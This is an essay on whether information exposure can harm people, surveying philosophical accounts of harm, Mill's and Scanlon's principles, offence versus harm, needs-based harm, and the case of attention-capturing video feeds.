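# Can exposure to information harm? The dispute over non-physical harm and attention-capturing design

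## What harm means and which cases are disputed

Non-physical harm is harm caused by perceiving information, or another person's words or images, without anything touching the body. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it exists and how far it extends. Some hold that exposure alone never harms anyone, while others hold that it plainly can. A third group thinks the real complaint is about violated rights, and would be valid even if nobody ended up worse off. Since companies began tuning their products to hold people's attention, critics have also argued that such design does its own kind of damage, regardless of the content it shows.

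Information can affect people without any physical contact. A doctor gives a patient a true diagnosis of a serious disease, and the patient leaves frightened. Someone sends a former partner abusive messages for months, and the former partner stops answering calls from friends. A video app with an endless feed keeps a user up until three in the morning with recipes and dog videos, none of which would trouble anyone on its own, and the user goes to work on four hours' sleep.

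The label "non-physical" conflates two questions about such cases. One is whether the effect arrives by contact or by exposure, and the other is whether it is a bodily injury, mental suffering, lost time or attention, or lowered standing in other people's eyes. Answering one does not answer the other. Contact can have mental effects, as when a blow to the head leads to months of low mood, and exposure can have bodily ones, as when a feed keeps someone from sleeping enough. The diagnosis brings fear and grief. The messages cause mental suffering and, if other people read them, perhaps lowered standing too. Someone who says that the feed "does no physical harm" may mean that the app touched nobody, which is true, or that it did not harm the user's body, which may well be false if the user lost sleep.

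The meaning of "harm" matters in this dispute because of John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the only purpose for which society may rightly use power over a person "against his will, is to prevent harm to others". Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* concludes that harmless actions are none of the state's business. Cohen's *Harm* (2018) adds that the principle rules out force and coercion but not argument and persuasion, and that harm permits interference without requiring it. So unless exposure can harm, a state that follows Mill has no ground to restrain the sender of the messages or the maker of the app, however much misery they cause. If exposure can harm, the state must still decide whether to intervene.

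### The main accounts of harm

The principle does not define harm, and philosophers have offered at least half a dozen definitions. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, tests several of them against requirements that the philosopher Ben Bradley proposed. A definition should fit the clear cases and identify something all harms have in common. It should not assume that harming is always wrong or depend on any one theory of well-being, meaning how well a person's life goes. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes being in a harmed state from being harmed by someone, a distinction that becomes important later. If Ann throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose, one can ask whether Bob is in a harmed state and, separately, whether Ann harmed him.

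The most popular definition of harm is the counterfactual account, on which an event harms you if you are worse off than you would have been without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone, comparing how a person fares as a result of the event with how they fare in the closest world where it does not occur. The account can count losses that nobody feels as harms. As Pitcovski (2022) points out in *Explaining Harm*, being dead is not painful, but someone who dies at twenty loses the decades of good life that would otherwise have followed.

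The counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it, gives implausible results when someone decides not to give a gift. In a case that Unruh takes from Duncan Purves, Batman intends to give Robin golf clubs but tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off had Batman never tried them, so the account implies that Robin is harmed, though most people would see only a failure to benefit. Justin Klocksiem replies that we should distinguish between there being a harm and an agent's having done harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise three sets of problems for this reply in *Doing Harm*.

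Pre-emption, where one bad event takes the place of another at least as bad, causes the opposite problem. Immerman's *Harm, baselines* discusses a case from Alastair Norcross in which Bobby Knight, furious with a philosopher called Phil, applies his anger-management training and only chokes him. Without the training, Knight would have dismembered Phil. Since Phil would otherwise have been worse off, the counterfactual test implies that the choking does him no harm. Immerman argues that the comparison point is itself terrible and that a sound comparison needs a neutral one. Immerman proposes asking whether the victim is worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them.

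On the temporal account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before it, so there is no need to guess what might have happened otherwise. But this test can count a helpful treatment as harmful. Immerman imagines a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor gives a treatment that slows the decline. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, yet the treatment helped. This is why medical researchers compare patients who had a treatment with patients who did not. The test can also miss harm. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, describe a mother who drugs her recovering son so that some of his symptoms become chronic. She has obviously harmed him, even though he is no worse off than he was before she drugged him.

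Unruh thinks critics have dismissed the temporal account of harm too quickly. Unruh argues that the declining patient does suffer a harm. It would be absurd to add that the doctor inflicted it, but the temporal account doesn't address who inflicted a harm. Unruh concedes, however, that a purely temporal test fails for a person who has had a painful condition since birth. That person has never been better off, so by this test they have suffered no harm.

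On causal accounts, an event harms you if it causes you to be in a bad state. The results depend on what "bad" means. If it means bad in itself, like pain, a painless death harms nobody. If it means worse than before, the account again fails to count the mother's drug as harmful. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, reads "bad" as "worse off" and makes the causal claim comparative, so that it concerns what an event caused in contrast with some alternative. Pitcovski also reports a case from Purves that is awkward for any causal account. A mother wants her child not to join a cult, but the child joins. The joining is itself the frustration of her desire, rather than a cause of it.

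Preventing or relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing equal or even larger benefits. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Seana Shiffrin (2012) argues that definitions that treat harm as being made worse off and benefit as being made better off have difficulty explaining this asymmetry. A non-comparative account instead holds that an event harms you if it puts you in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. This is the causal account with "bad" read as bad in itself. In Shiffrin's version, as Rabenberg describes it, the bad state is a condition so foreign to a person that it conflicts with their will or is deeply disconnected from it.

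Rabenberg objects that a parent who orders a child to stop playing in the mud produces such a clash by words alone, without harming the child. A better-known problem is the loss that still leaves someone well off, as when a billionaire loses a thousand dollars or a brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence. Shiffrin accepts that the billionaire is not harmed, but Rabenberg finds this strange and counts both losses as harms. With a separate threshold for each part of well-being, a billionaire's broken leg would count as a harm, but the genius's injury still would not, because average intelligence is adequate.

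On Unruh's hybrid account, you suffer harm if your well-being is below the threshold at which life goes badly or lower than it was before. The painful condition from birth satisfies the first clause and the genius satisfies the second. Critics object that the definition counts the mere end of a temporary benefit as a harm and overlooks the harm of death. Unruh (2024) defends it on both points in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*. Honma (本間), in the Japanese paper *害のハイブリッド説の批判的検討* ("A Critical Examination of the Hybrid Account of Harm"), finds the defence unsuccessful and adds that the two clauses do not explain harm in a unified way.

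Joel Feinberg was writing about the criminal law and wanted a sense of "harm" that suited Mill's principle. He defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests, meaning the things they have a stake in. There must be both a setback and a wrong. He gives the example of a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over. The fall would set back their interests, but someone who sneezes does not wrong them, and they cannot ask the government to stop other people from sneezing. Cohen, who defends a version of this account, concludes that open and honest discussion on a campus wrongs nobody and therefore harms nobody, even when it hurts people.

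The account still needs a starting point from which to measure a setback. In Cohen's example, Sue is drowning when a boat approaches and then turns away. The boater has set back Sue's interests if the starting point is dry land, but has only failed to advance them if it is her position in the water. And because the account includes wrongness in its definition of harm, two people who disagree about what the sender of a message owes its reader will also disagree about harm. Feinberg included wrongness on purpose, but this conflicts with Bradley's requirement that a definition not presuppose the wrongness of harming.

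### Two users of a feed

The disagreement is easier to see in an invented example that scores well-being from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and anything lower is ill-being. Mia scored 60 before she started using a video feed and scores 64 now. Without the feed she would have scored 70, because she would have slept more and seen more of her friends. Leo fell from 60 to 45 using the same feed, but he would also have fallen to 45 using a rival app.

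| Account | There is harm if the present level is | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | below what it would have been | Harm (64 < 70) | No harm (45 = 45) |
| Temporal | below what it was before | No harm (64 > 60) | Harm (45 < 60) |
| Non-comparative | below 50 | No harm (64 > 50) | Harm (45 < 50) |
| Hybrid | below 50 or below what it was before | No harm | Harm |

On the causal account, whether Mia or Leo was harmed depends on what counts as a "bad state". On Feinberg's account, it also depends on whether the company owed either of them anything different, which no scale measures.

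The case for harm to Mia rests on six points she never got, so it matters whether the company is in Batman's position. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) contrast two cases in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*. Suppose a friend plans to surprise you with a concert ticket and then decides to keep it. Many people see no harm there. Now suppose the friend still means to give you the ticket, but a thief takes it during the night. The thief has harmed you, although you miss the same concert. A feed that takes up hours when Mia would have slept looks more like the thief. If the feed had displaced nothing and had only been duller or less useful than the company could have made it, it would look like the friend.

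Leo's case is another example of pre-emption. The counterfactual account has the uncomfortable implication that if both apps would have had the same effect, neither has harmed him or any other user in his position. Pitcovski describes Neil Feit's repair, which treats several events together as the harm when no single one of them makes the difference. If Leo would have stayed at 60 with neither app on offer, the two apps together account for a loss of 15 points. Feit's repair does not determine how much of that loss each company is responsible for.

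Norcross takes the more radical view that no act harms anyone as a matter of basic fact, and that talk of harm makes sense only relative to a context. *Some Acts Really Harm* presents his view this way before arguing against it. On this view, Leo's critic, who compares the feed with a night's sleep, and the company's lawyer, who compares it with the rival app, could both be right. Johansson and Risberg reply that "harmful" does not shift with context as "tall" does, since a mosquito bite is still harmful in a conversation about deaths. The example shows that small harms are still harms beside large ones, but it does less to settle what to compare something with when deciding whether it is harmful, which is what Leo's critic and the lawyer disagree about.

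### Harm in one respect, wrongs and offence

An event can be bad for someone in one way and good for them on the whole. Unruh's example is a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal and gets a bonus for the goal. Philosophers call the injury a *pro tanto* harm, meaning a harm in one respect, and use "overall harm" for the balance of all the effects. On most accounts, a true diagnosis that frightens a patient harms them in one respect, but the patient can still end up better off overall if the news leads them to get treatment.

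A crude counterfactual test can also count a diagnosis as harmful because of the disease it reports. Johansson and Risberg imagine an all-knowing being who believes that Robin is in pain. If the being had not believed this, it would have been because Robin was not in pain, so the test makes the belief itself harmful to Robin. That is silly, because the belief reflects the pain and adds nothing to it. Similarly, most of what is bad in a patient's position is the disease. The harm of telling the patient includes only what the telling causes, such as fear, a sleepless week, and perhaps the loss of months of peace that the patient might otherwise have had.

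To wrong someone is to breach what one owes them, which may or may not leave them worse off. Rabenberg uses the billionaire example again to show the difference between wronging and harming. If a thief takes the thousand dollars, the thief wrongs the billionaire, but the loss is the same as if the billionaire had carelessly lost the money. One can also wrong someone without harming them. Someone who secretly reads a neighbour's letters and never tells anyone has wronged the neighbour, perhaps without lowering their well-being at all.

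Offence is a disliked mental state, such as disgust or outrage, directed at what someone else does or says, and Feinberg treated it separately from harm. A commuter may feel disgust at a poster and forget it by lunchtime. When someone receives months of threats from a former partner, however, their fear and withdrawal from friends outlast the reading of any one message. The boundary between offence and harm can blur, and many small offences may add up to harm.

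None of the main accounts of harm requires bodily contact. Johansson and Risberg list humiliating and threatening people alongside punching and kicking them as ways to affect someone's well-being for the worse. Anyone who denies that exposure alone can harm therefore needs a further premise, and Judith Jarvis Thomson supplied material for one. Shiffrin reports that Thomson thought pain and nausea may give the sufferer a claim against others, but that grief, indignation, disgust, anger and disappointment do not give rise to claims by themselves, since they depend on what the sufferer believes. By that test, the patient's grief at a diagnosis grounds no claim by itself, but the argument does not rule out a claim for the app user's exhaustion, because lack of sleep does not depend on belief. A needs-based account of harm, the subject of McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi's *Needs, harms, and liberalism*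 (2025), might supply a different premise.

### Doubts about the concept itself

Because definitions of harm face so many counterexamples, Bradley argued in 2012 that ethics would do better without the concept. He did not deny that people have reason to avoid pain and death. As Johansson and Risberg reconstruct his argument, every tidy definition fails, and the notion is probably a "Frankensteinian jumble" unfit for stating moral principles. He also suspected that people more readily call an act harmful when they already think it wrong, which would leave the judgements philosophers use to test definitions "muddied by moralizing". Nils Holtug doubts, more narrowly, that any account of harm makes Mill's principle plausible.

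Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of the existing definitions does not show that the concept is a jumble. If the counterfactual account goes wrong in the golf clubs case by finding too much harm, adding more clauses to it can only worsen the problem. And if moralising distorts some judgements, a definition can be excused for conflicting with them. They also propose that to harm someone is to adversely affect their well-being. A stock-market crash can adversely affect an economy even if another crash would have happened in its place, and in the same way Knight harms Phil by choking him, whatever else Knight might have done.

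That definition is hard to dispute, but for the same reason it gives little help with Mia, since people disagree about whether her missing six points amount to an adverse effect. Johansson and Risberg concede that their definition is less informative than its rivals. Cohen, who also rejects Bradley's conclusion, sees this as an advantage because we can reason by analogy from uncontroversial cases of harm to controversial ones. In practice, people who argue about feeds or messages can take most of Bradley's advice and still use the word "harm", provided they state which comparison they mean.

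A newer objection targets only the counterfactual account. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues that the account fails in most standard cases of harm, whereas earlier critics had mainly shown that it fails in special cases. According to Wingårdh, in most standard cases it is not true that the victim would have been better off without the event, but it is also not true that the victim would not have been better off.

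Pitcovski and Peet had earlier described a closely related problem. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, "she would have been better off" is true only if she is better off in every one of the closest worlds where the event does not happen. If physical processes are chancy, those worlds include a few in which something very unlikely happens. In one of them, someone who escapes an early death might suffer a random fluctuation that damages the pain centre of the brain and leaves them in agony for life. One such world is enough to keep the claim from being true. Mia's evenings raise the same difficulty even if physical processes are not chancy, because without the feed she might have slept, or she might have sat up quarrelling with her flatmate.

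One way to avoid the problem is to insist that a single world is always the closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who both helped to develop the standard theory, disagreed about whether worlds can tie for closest. If they can't, then either she would have been better off or she would not. Pitcovski and Peet consider a version of this view and find its consequence absurd. On that view, nobody could know that any famine had harmed its victims, because nobody could tell which world was the closest.

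A better reply uses probabilities. *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, by Hájek, considers a similar defence of consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their outcomes, and the defence can be adapted to harm. Suppose that without the feed Mia had a 90 per cent chance of being at 70 and a 10 per cent chance of being at 50. Her expected level is then 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68. She is at 64, so she is four points worse off than she could have expected to be, even though it is not strictly true that she *would* have been better off without the feed. Pitcovski and Peet discuss a related reply, which requires only that she be better off in most of the closest worlds without the feed, and Mia meets that condition too.

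Pitcovski and Peet object that the "most worlds" test gives odd results when what actually happens is very improbable. In their example, Buster, whose life is wretched, jumps from a cliff and a passer-by saves him. A wildly improbable event in Jeff Bezos's brain then leads Bezos to give him ten billion dollars, on which he lives splendidly. The rescue benefited Buster enormously. Yet in most of the worlds where someone saves him, his life stays wretched, so by this test the fatal fall would not have harmed him. Pitcovski and Peet deny that such cases are marginal enough to ignore. They may be right about the general definition, but the objection has little force for a feed with millions of users, where we want to know the typical outcome. An experiment that compares people who have the app with people who do not estimates an average of that kind. It cannot show what would have happened to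 Mia, which a court would have to consider if she sued.

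## The view that exposure alone does not harm

People who hold that exposure alone does not harm usually accept that words can hurt, but they deny that hurt feelings, outrage or a changed mind count as harm under Mill's principle. Some argue that hearers are responsible for what they believe and do. Others distinguish what people need from what they approve of, an argument that is harder to dismiss. Critics of speech restrictions also doubt, on psychological grounds, that ordinary speech does the damage its opponents describe.

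### The corn dealer and Scanlon's principle

Mill's example in *On Liberty* is the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. Anyone may publish it in the press, but the state may punish a person who voices it to "an excited mob assembled before the house of a corn-dealer", or who hands it round the same mob on a placard. The opinion is the same each time, but in front of the mob it becomes a "positive instigation to some mischievous act". Mill is concerned with the harm the mob is about to do. A dealer who reads the opinion in the press may well be furious, but Mill does not treat that fury as a reason to silence anyone.

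The philosopher Melina Constantine Bell, who wants to restrict racist and sexist insults, thinks that the inflammatory words before a mob in Mill's example bypass rational consideration, and that bigoted jokes do the same. Steinhoff (2023), in *Against the Harm Argument for Censorship*, replies that Mill was just as opposed to coolly planned murder, so bypassing reason cannot be what troubled him. Steinhoff is probably right about Mill, because the passage mentions instigation and at most the word "excited" supports Bell's reading. But on Steinhoff's reading, the example concerns only harm that speech causes through other people's acts, so it leaves open whether words can harm the person who hears them.

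The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed Mill's idea in a 1972 article, *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*. His "Millian Principle" names two kinds of harm that can never help to justify a legal restriction on expression. The first is the harm of coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone expressed. The second is the harm that results when expression persuades people that a harmful act is worth performing and they perform it. A pamphlet that misleads its readers about a tax causes the first kind, and any harm that follows from its persuading them to stop paying is of the second kind. Both kinds are mediated by judgement, meaning that they occur only because the hearer considers the message and believes or decides something.

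MIT OpenCourseWare's 2012 lecture notes, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, lay out the argument. A government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still seeing themselves as equal, rational agents who decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. If they let the state shield them from false beliefs, they would give it the power to remove the material they need to judge independently. Letting it ban people from advocating lawbreaking would likewise deprive them of some of the grounds for deciding whether to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* accordingly classes the theory as a constraint on how a state may justify its laws, not a right.

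Scanlon's principle gives less support than one might expect to the view that exposure does not harm. Scanlon calls the false beliefs that expression causes harms, and only forbids the state to use them to justify restricting expression. He also meant to allow laws against expression that produces harmful or unpleasant states of mind, such as threats. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes include the question of why the principle's first clause, which covers false beliefs, does not protect threats as well. A natural answer is that the victim of a threat need not be deceived. The harm is the fear, and the belief behind it may be true. So even in 1972, Scanlon's principle would have let a state count the fear that a former partner's messages cause as a reason to restrict them.

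Scanlon later gave up the principle, calling it a mistaken appeal to autonomy in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011). He complains that writers use "autonomy" to mean several different things, but he thinks the appeal fails even in his own earlier sense, that hearers are responsible for their own beliefs, because it is "implausibly broad". If that responsibility ruled out every law against misleading people, it would rule out laws against false advertising. Scanlon now asks which interests are at stake and whether a given power threatens them. Citizens have a strong interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government with the power to suppress political falsehoods would plainly threaten it, whereas a law against lying about what is in a tin of soup may help people decide. He still accepts the principle for public discourse, as a conclusion about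 which legal arrangements best protect speakers and hearers. Godfrey-Smith (2026) uses the older argument to defend wide tolerance of expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

If the principle rests on the danger of giving governments certain powers, it does not support the claim that deceived people are unharmed. Suppose a doctor falsely tells a healthy patient that they have months to live, and the patient sells their house. The patient believed the doctor and chose to sell, but it would be strange to conclude that the doctor did no harm. A defender of the view has to say which effects of exposure are harms, because the involvement of the hearer's judgement does not determine whether an effect is one.

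### Needs come before harm

The most developed attempt to draw that line is the needs-based account of McLeod and colleagues. They split Mill's harm principle into two claims, that preventing harm to others is a moral reason for coercion and that it is the only one. They reject the second claim because violated rights may also justify coercion. The first faces what they call a "scope problem", because liberals need a conception of harm narrow enough to protect basic liberties but broad enough to include real harms. If outrage is a harm, the state has a reason to suppress every blasphemous novel. Other reasons may outweigh this one, but they think outrage should not count as a reason at all. They also observe that people can fake offence more convincingly than injury, and that offence, unlike harm, is something people take and can take unreasonably.

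McLeod and colleagues explain harm through needs, rather than defining a need as something whose absence would harm you. An absolute need is one that a being has no power to give up. A hunger striker can refuse food but cannot stop needing it, while a would-be murderer can stop needing a weapon by dropping the plan. People know their desires by introspection, but they can be wrong about their needs. Plants have needs too, so harm in its basic form does not require a mind. Pain is normally a symptom that something is wrong, as in medicine, and a mild, brief pain may be bad without being a harm.

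Living things also need the capacities they use to meet their needs. A jaguar that loses a leg is harmed because it can no longer hunt as it did. Captivity typically harms a jaguar too, even though it probably eats more regularly in a zoo than in the wild, because it cannot use its ability to hunt. Humans have further needs as persons and citizens. Here McLeod and colleagues borrow from the political philosopher John Rawls, who described two "moral powers", the capacity to judge what is just and the capacity to form a conception of the good (a view of what is worth pursuing in life).

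On their definition, one party's conduct harms another if and only if it does at least one of the following:

1. It causes or prolongs damage to the other that removes, suspends or diminishes a power to meet needs, or that stops such a power from developing.
2. It causes or prolongs conditions in the other's environment that interfere with the development or full exercise of those powers or, in the case of persons and those who can become persons, with "the full and informed exercise of the moral powers".

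Damage in the first clause means a real change in the victim, such as a lost limb or an infection. The second clause extends harm beyond bodily damage, as when captivity keeps the jaguar from hunting. Neither clause requires comparing the victim's state with an earlier or alternative one, so the definition avoids several puzzles that rival definitions face. When Batman keeps the golf clubs, Robin loses no capacity and suffers no harm. If a feed impairs Leo's ability to sleep, it harms him even though a rival app would have done the same. The definition also counts prolonging damage as harm, so it covers the mother who drugs her recovering son.

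### Why offence is not harm on this account

McLeod and colleagues give two reasons for excluding offence. The first is that offence, unlike harm, has an object. A person is offended by something, so they have to be aware of it, but they can be harmed by an act they never learn about, as when someone secretly contaminates their water.

The second concerns how offence arises. People take offence because they judge an act indecorous, heretical or unjust, or see it as a threat to what they value. The reaction depends on their own conception of the good, and they use their moral powers in having it. On this account, a stimulus "filtered through" that conception cannot cause harm. Otherwise two people could read the same cartoon and only the devout one would be harmed, and the state would have to favour one view of the good to prevent it. McLeod and colleagues treat disrespect similarly. A law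 that confines an ethnic minority to its home region disrespects even villagers who would never have left, but it does not harm them if it changes nothing in their lives. It may well wrong them, which on this account is a separate reason to oppose it.

The first reason shows that offence and harm are different things, but not that offence can never cause harm. Grief has an object too, and people in grief sometimes stop eating. The second reason looks stronger but has a weak step. McLeod and colleagues point out that only beings who already have the moral powers can take offence, so offence cannot prevent anyone from acquiring them. They add that an episode of "mere offence" cannot take those powers away or limit their exercise. But needing an ability in order to be offended does not protect that ability from damage, just as a person must be able to walk in order to trip, yet a bad enough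 fall can stop them walking. The claim depends largely on the word "mere". An episode that left someone unable to think clearly for a month would presumably no longer count as mere offence, and whether that ever happens is an empirical question.

The ban on filtered harm also fits awkwardly with the definition, which requires only that someone's conduct caused damage to a capacity. A blasphemous play might shake a believer so badly that they cannot sleep for weeks. This looks like harm under the first clause, but it is not harm under the filter rule. One could say that the believer suffers a harm that the playwright did not inflict, much as Unruh separates suffering harm from being harmed by someone. That would keep the liberal result, but it would add a condition about responsibility to a definition that was supposed to be purely causal.

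### The definition applied to the three cases

The patient's fear on hearing a true diagnosis is not in itself a harm on the needs-based account. Unlike offence, the fear does not depend on the patient's moral views, since almost anyone would fear the disease, but fear alone removes no capacity. A week of being unable to sleep or eat would count as a harm, at least while it lasted. Telling the patient also has a benefit that the other accounts of harm do not single out. Someone who knows they are ill can decide what to do with the time they have, so the diagnosis supports an informed exercise of the second moral power. A doctor who hid the diagnosis might obstruct that power.

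Disgust at the insults in the abusive messages is offence, however justified. Fear of a credible threat is different because it depends on what the sender might do and hardly at all on the recipient's view of the good. If the recipient stops going out, or stops answering friends' calls because any call might be the sender, the messages have changed the conditions of the recipient's life and restricted the use of ordinary capacities. That appears to satisfy the second clause, and also the first if the fear makes the recipient physically ill.

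The attention-capturing feed is the hardest case to classify. Sleep is an absolute need, and a user who goes to work after four hours of it has not met that need. But the user could have put the phone down, while a caged jaguar cannot open its cage. If stopping was easy, the user had the power to meet the need and didn't use it. If the product made stopping hard, it interfered with that power, and experiments can examine how hard it makes stopping. This applies even if the videos were as harmless as recipes. The argument that excludes offence from harm doesn't clear the app, because the user wasn't offended.

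Although this account is designed to keep offensive speech out of the category of harm, its reference to moral powers may bring some attention-capturing design in. Forming and revising a conception of the good takes time, attention and some grasp of the alternatives. A feed that regularly absorbs the hours someone might have spent on this, through methods the user does not know about, could count as a condition that hinders the "full and informed exercise" of that power. This is an inference from the definition, not a claim that McLeod and colleagues make.

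The inference needs limits because "full" sets a high standard. Night shifts, newborn babies and gripping novels also take up hours in which a person might reflect on how to live. If all of these hinder the full exercise of the moral powers, the scope problem returns. A defender could require the hindrance to be serious and lasting. This would exclude a few late nights but might include years of compulsive use during adolescence, particularly as the definition covers those who are still becoming persons.

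### Doubts about the psychology

We cannot learn from definitions how often speech disables anyone. Steinhoff argues that writers who have turned to psychology for an answer have misused it, and gives two examples. The first is Ann Cudd, a philosopher and university administrator, who proposed in 2019 that hostile speech can traumatise people by shattering their assumptions that the world is benevolent and meaningful and that they are worthy. Cudd cited brain research to suggest that the damage may be physical.

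Steinhoff checked Cudd's references. In one study, experimenters stressed rats by injecting them repeatedly or by confining them in tight bags for three hours a day for a week. Another study pooled brain scans of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who had been through rape, combat, childhood maltreatment or similar experiences. The chapter on shattered assumptions dealt with violence and violation by other people. As Steinhoff describes them, none of these sources tested the effects of a slur or a photograph of a lynching, which are among Cudd's examples. Cudd also cited a review of how stress affects the body, but did not mention its conclusion that stress can also have beneficial effects.

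Bell, the second example, sets a stricter standard, under which suffering must be so severe, prolonged or constantly repeated that it becomes incapacitating. In one of the studies Bell relied on, women who watched sexist comedy sketches afterwards showed more "self-objectification", or viewing oneself as a body on display, than women who watched neutral ones. But the researchers called the state transitory, and another team acknowledged that nobody had directly examined the long-term emotional consequences of sexist humour at work. For racist speech, Bell extrapolated from a review of discrimination in areas such as housing, policing and medical care, and even there the findings on physical health were mixed. Steinhoff concludes that Bell's evidence does not meet Bell's own standard.

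This is a persuasive criticism of those studies, but it does not show that sustained abuse is harmless, because the lack of long-term research leaves that question open. Bell's standard is also strikingly close to the needs-based one. McLeod and colleagues list Bell among the writers with an expansive conception of harm, but their own definition would usually count an incapacitating experience as a harm too. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often words incapacitate people.

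Steinhoff also tries to reduce Cudd's position to absurdity. In Steinhoff's example, a lecturer is about to press a button on a machine whose rays will give some students brain damage. The students may shoot the lecturer if that is the only way to prevent it. So if slurs or photographs in a lecture really cause brain damage, students may shoot to prevent those as well. This argument is effective against the claim that a single remark can injure as severely as deadly force, but much weaker against the claim that months of abuse wear a person down, since no single message poses the immediate danger that would justify killing in self-defence.

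In the same article, Steinhoff also argues, without relying on psychology, that liberal democracies protect people against severe violations of their rights and not against harm in general. For example, someone who opens a restaurant may ruin the one next door. The law can give everyone an equal freedom to open restaurants, but it cannot protect everyone equally from the results. Similarly, a ban on insults sets back the interests of people who would rather risk hearing insults than lose the freedom to utter them. But in this argument Steinhoff grants that speech may harm and denies only that harm is enough to justify a ban.

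The psychologist Nick Haslam offers an explanation for why claims about harmful speech have multiplied. In a 2016 article, he coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of psychology's harm-related concepts, using abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice as examples. These concepts spread outwards to new kinds of phenomena, as when "bullying" came to include conduct online and among adults at work, and downwards to milder cases, as when "trauma" came to include much less extreme events than before. If Haslam is right, a rise in reports of harm may partly reflect a change in what people count as harm, which is a reason for caution with surveys that ask people whether something traumatised them. This does not prove that the wider concepts are mistaken, and Haslam saw the trend as mixed because a broader concept can also bring real mistreatment to light.

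Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt go further and argue that widening the idea of harm itself does damage. They made the case in a 2017 essay, replying to one by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett that defended the opposite view, and again in their 2018 book *The Coddling of the American Mind*. In their view, telling students that words are violence teaches them to see the world as more dangerous than it is, which makes them more anxious, more fragile and readier to excuse physical violence in reply. They compare the mind to the immune system, which needs some exposure to germs to develop.

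The comparison supports some exposure to stress, as with a vaccine, but it gives no reason to think that months of threats build resilience. Their claim also undercuts the view that exposure never harms. If repeatedly hearing that words are violence makes students fragile, then hearing something can leave people worse off. Haidt has since argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media have damaged adolescents' mental health, so someone can doubt that words should be called violence and still be alarmed about feeds.

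### When words disable

The obvious objection to this view is that prolonged abuse or terror can disable a person just as a blow can. A man who phones his former wife every night and describes how he will kill her may leave her unable to work or leave the house. If a broken leg that kept her indoors would be a harm, it is hard to see why the effect of these calls would not be.

The best reply is to agree. On the needs-based account, the calls harm her because they disable her, not because she dislikes them. The harm would be the same if she had no moral opinion of the caller, just as the leg would be broken whatever she thought of the person who broke it. It also does not help the caller that the calls work through her beliefs, since she believes he may carry out his threats and has no reasonable way to decide otherwise. Experiments are needed to determine whether messages short of such threats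 can have comparable effects.

The reply replaces the claim that exposure alone never harms with the narrower claim that distress at what others say is a harm only if it impairs what a person can do. Physical contact makes no difference, because the same test applies to touch. A light slap that stings for a moment damages no capacity so, like an insult that only causes distress, it is not a harm. The law may still forbid the slap as a violation of the victim's rights.

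The difficult cases involve people who suffer but still function. Suppose the recipient of the messages sleeps and works normally and sees friends, but dreads the sound of the phone for half a year. McLeod and colleagues allow that a conscious being's welfare may have a subjective side, so they can accept that the dread makes this person's life worse, but they would have to deny that it is a harm. Many people will find that as hard to believe as the claim that six months of dull toothache is harmless if the sufferer never misses work. A defender could answer that dread always takes up some attention and so always hinders some capacity, but the same is true of outrage, so the view could no longer exclude offence. It would be more consistent to accept that the sender has not harmed the recipient but has wronged them, and that the state may stop him for that reason.

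## The view that exposure can harm

On a wider view of harm, people are harmed by whatever makes their lives go worse for them, whether it is a punch or something they read or hear. By this standard, someone who spends six months dreading the sound of the phone is harmed even if they sleep, work and see friends as before. People who hold this view then have to explain which of these harms anyone should try to prevent.

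### The simple argument

The argument has three premises:

1. To harm someone is to lower their well-being.
2. How someone feels is part of their well-being.
3. Exposure can make someone feel worse.

It follows that exposure can harm, at least in one respect. This doesn't establish how often exposure harms people or whether they still gain overall. The choice of comparison matters little here, because the frightened patient feels worse than before the appointment and worse than if the doctor had said nothing, and fear is a bad state in itself.

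Opponents reject different premises. McLeod and colleagues deny the first because they don't count a loss of well-being as a harm if it leaves a person's capacities intact. Cohen, following Feinberg, also denies it, arguing that a loss that wrongs nobody is not a harm in the sense relevant to Mill's principle. Hardly any philosophers deny the second, although American law sometimes comes close to rejecting it. Persad (2016) complains that the law widely recognises liability for physical injury but often discounts mental and emotional injury.

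Some people dispute the third premise, though it looks like common sense, because they think the hearer, not the speaker, produces the bad feeling. Brison (1998), in *Speech, Harm, and the Mind-Body Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, attributes to the civil-liberties lawyer Norman Dorsen the view that injury is in the psyche of the listener, much as beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Taken literally, this would mean that a former partner's threats are harmless and that the recipient's nerves are to blame. Steinhoff can accept all three premises, because his main objection is that harm is not enough to justify a ban.

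### Brison on sticks and stones

In 1996, when the US Supreme Court heard a case about an order that kept anti-abortion protesters fifteen feet away from people entering clinics, Justice Antonin Scalia recited the rhyme about sticks and stones and added, "That's the First Amendment". Brison, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, concedes that it isn't quite fair to hold a judge to an impromptu remark. But she thinks the rhyme expresses an assumption behind much American thinking about free speech, that words act on the mind, blows act on the body, and the law should deal only with injuries to the body. She argues that this division between mind and body is untenable.

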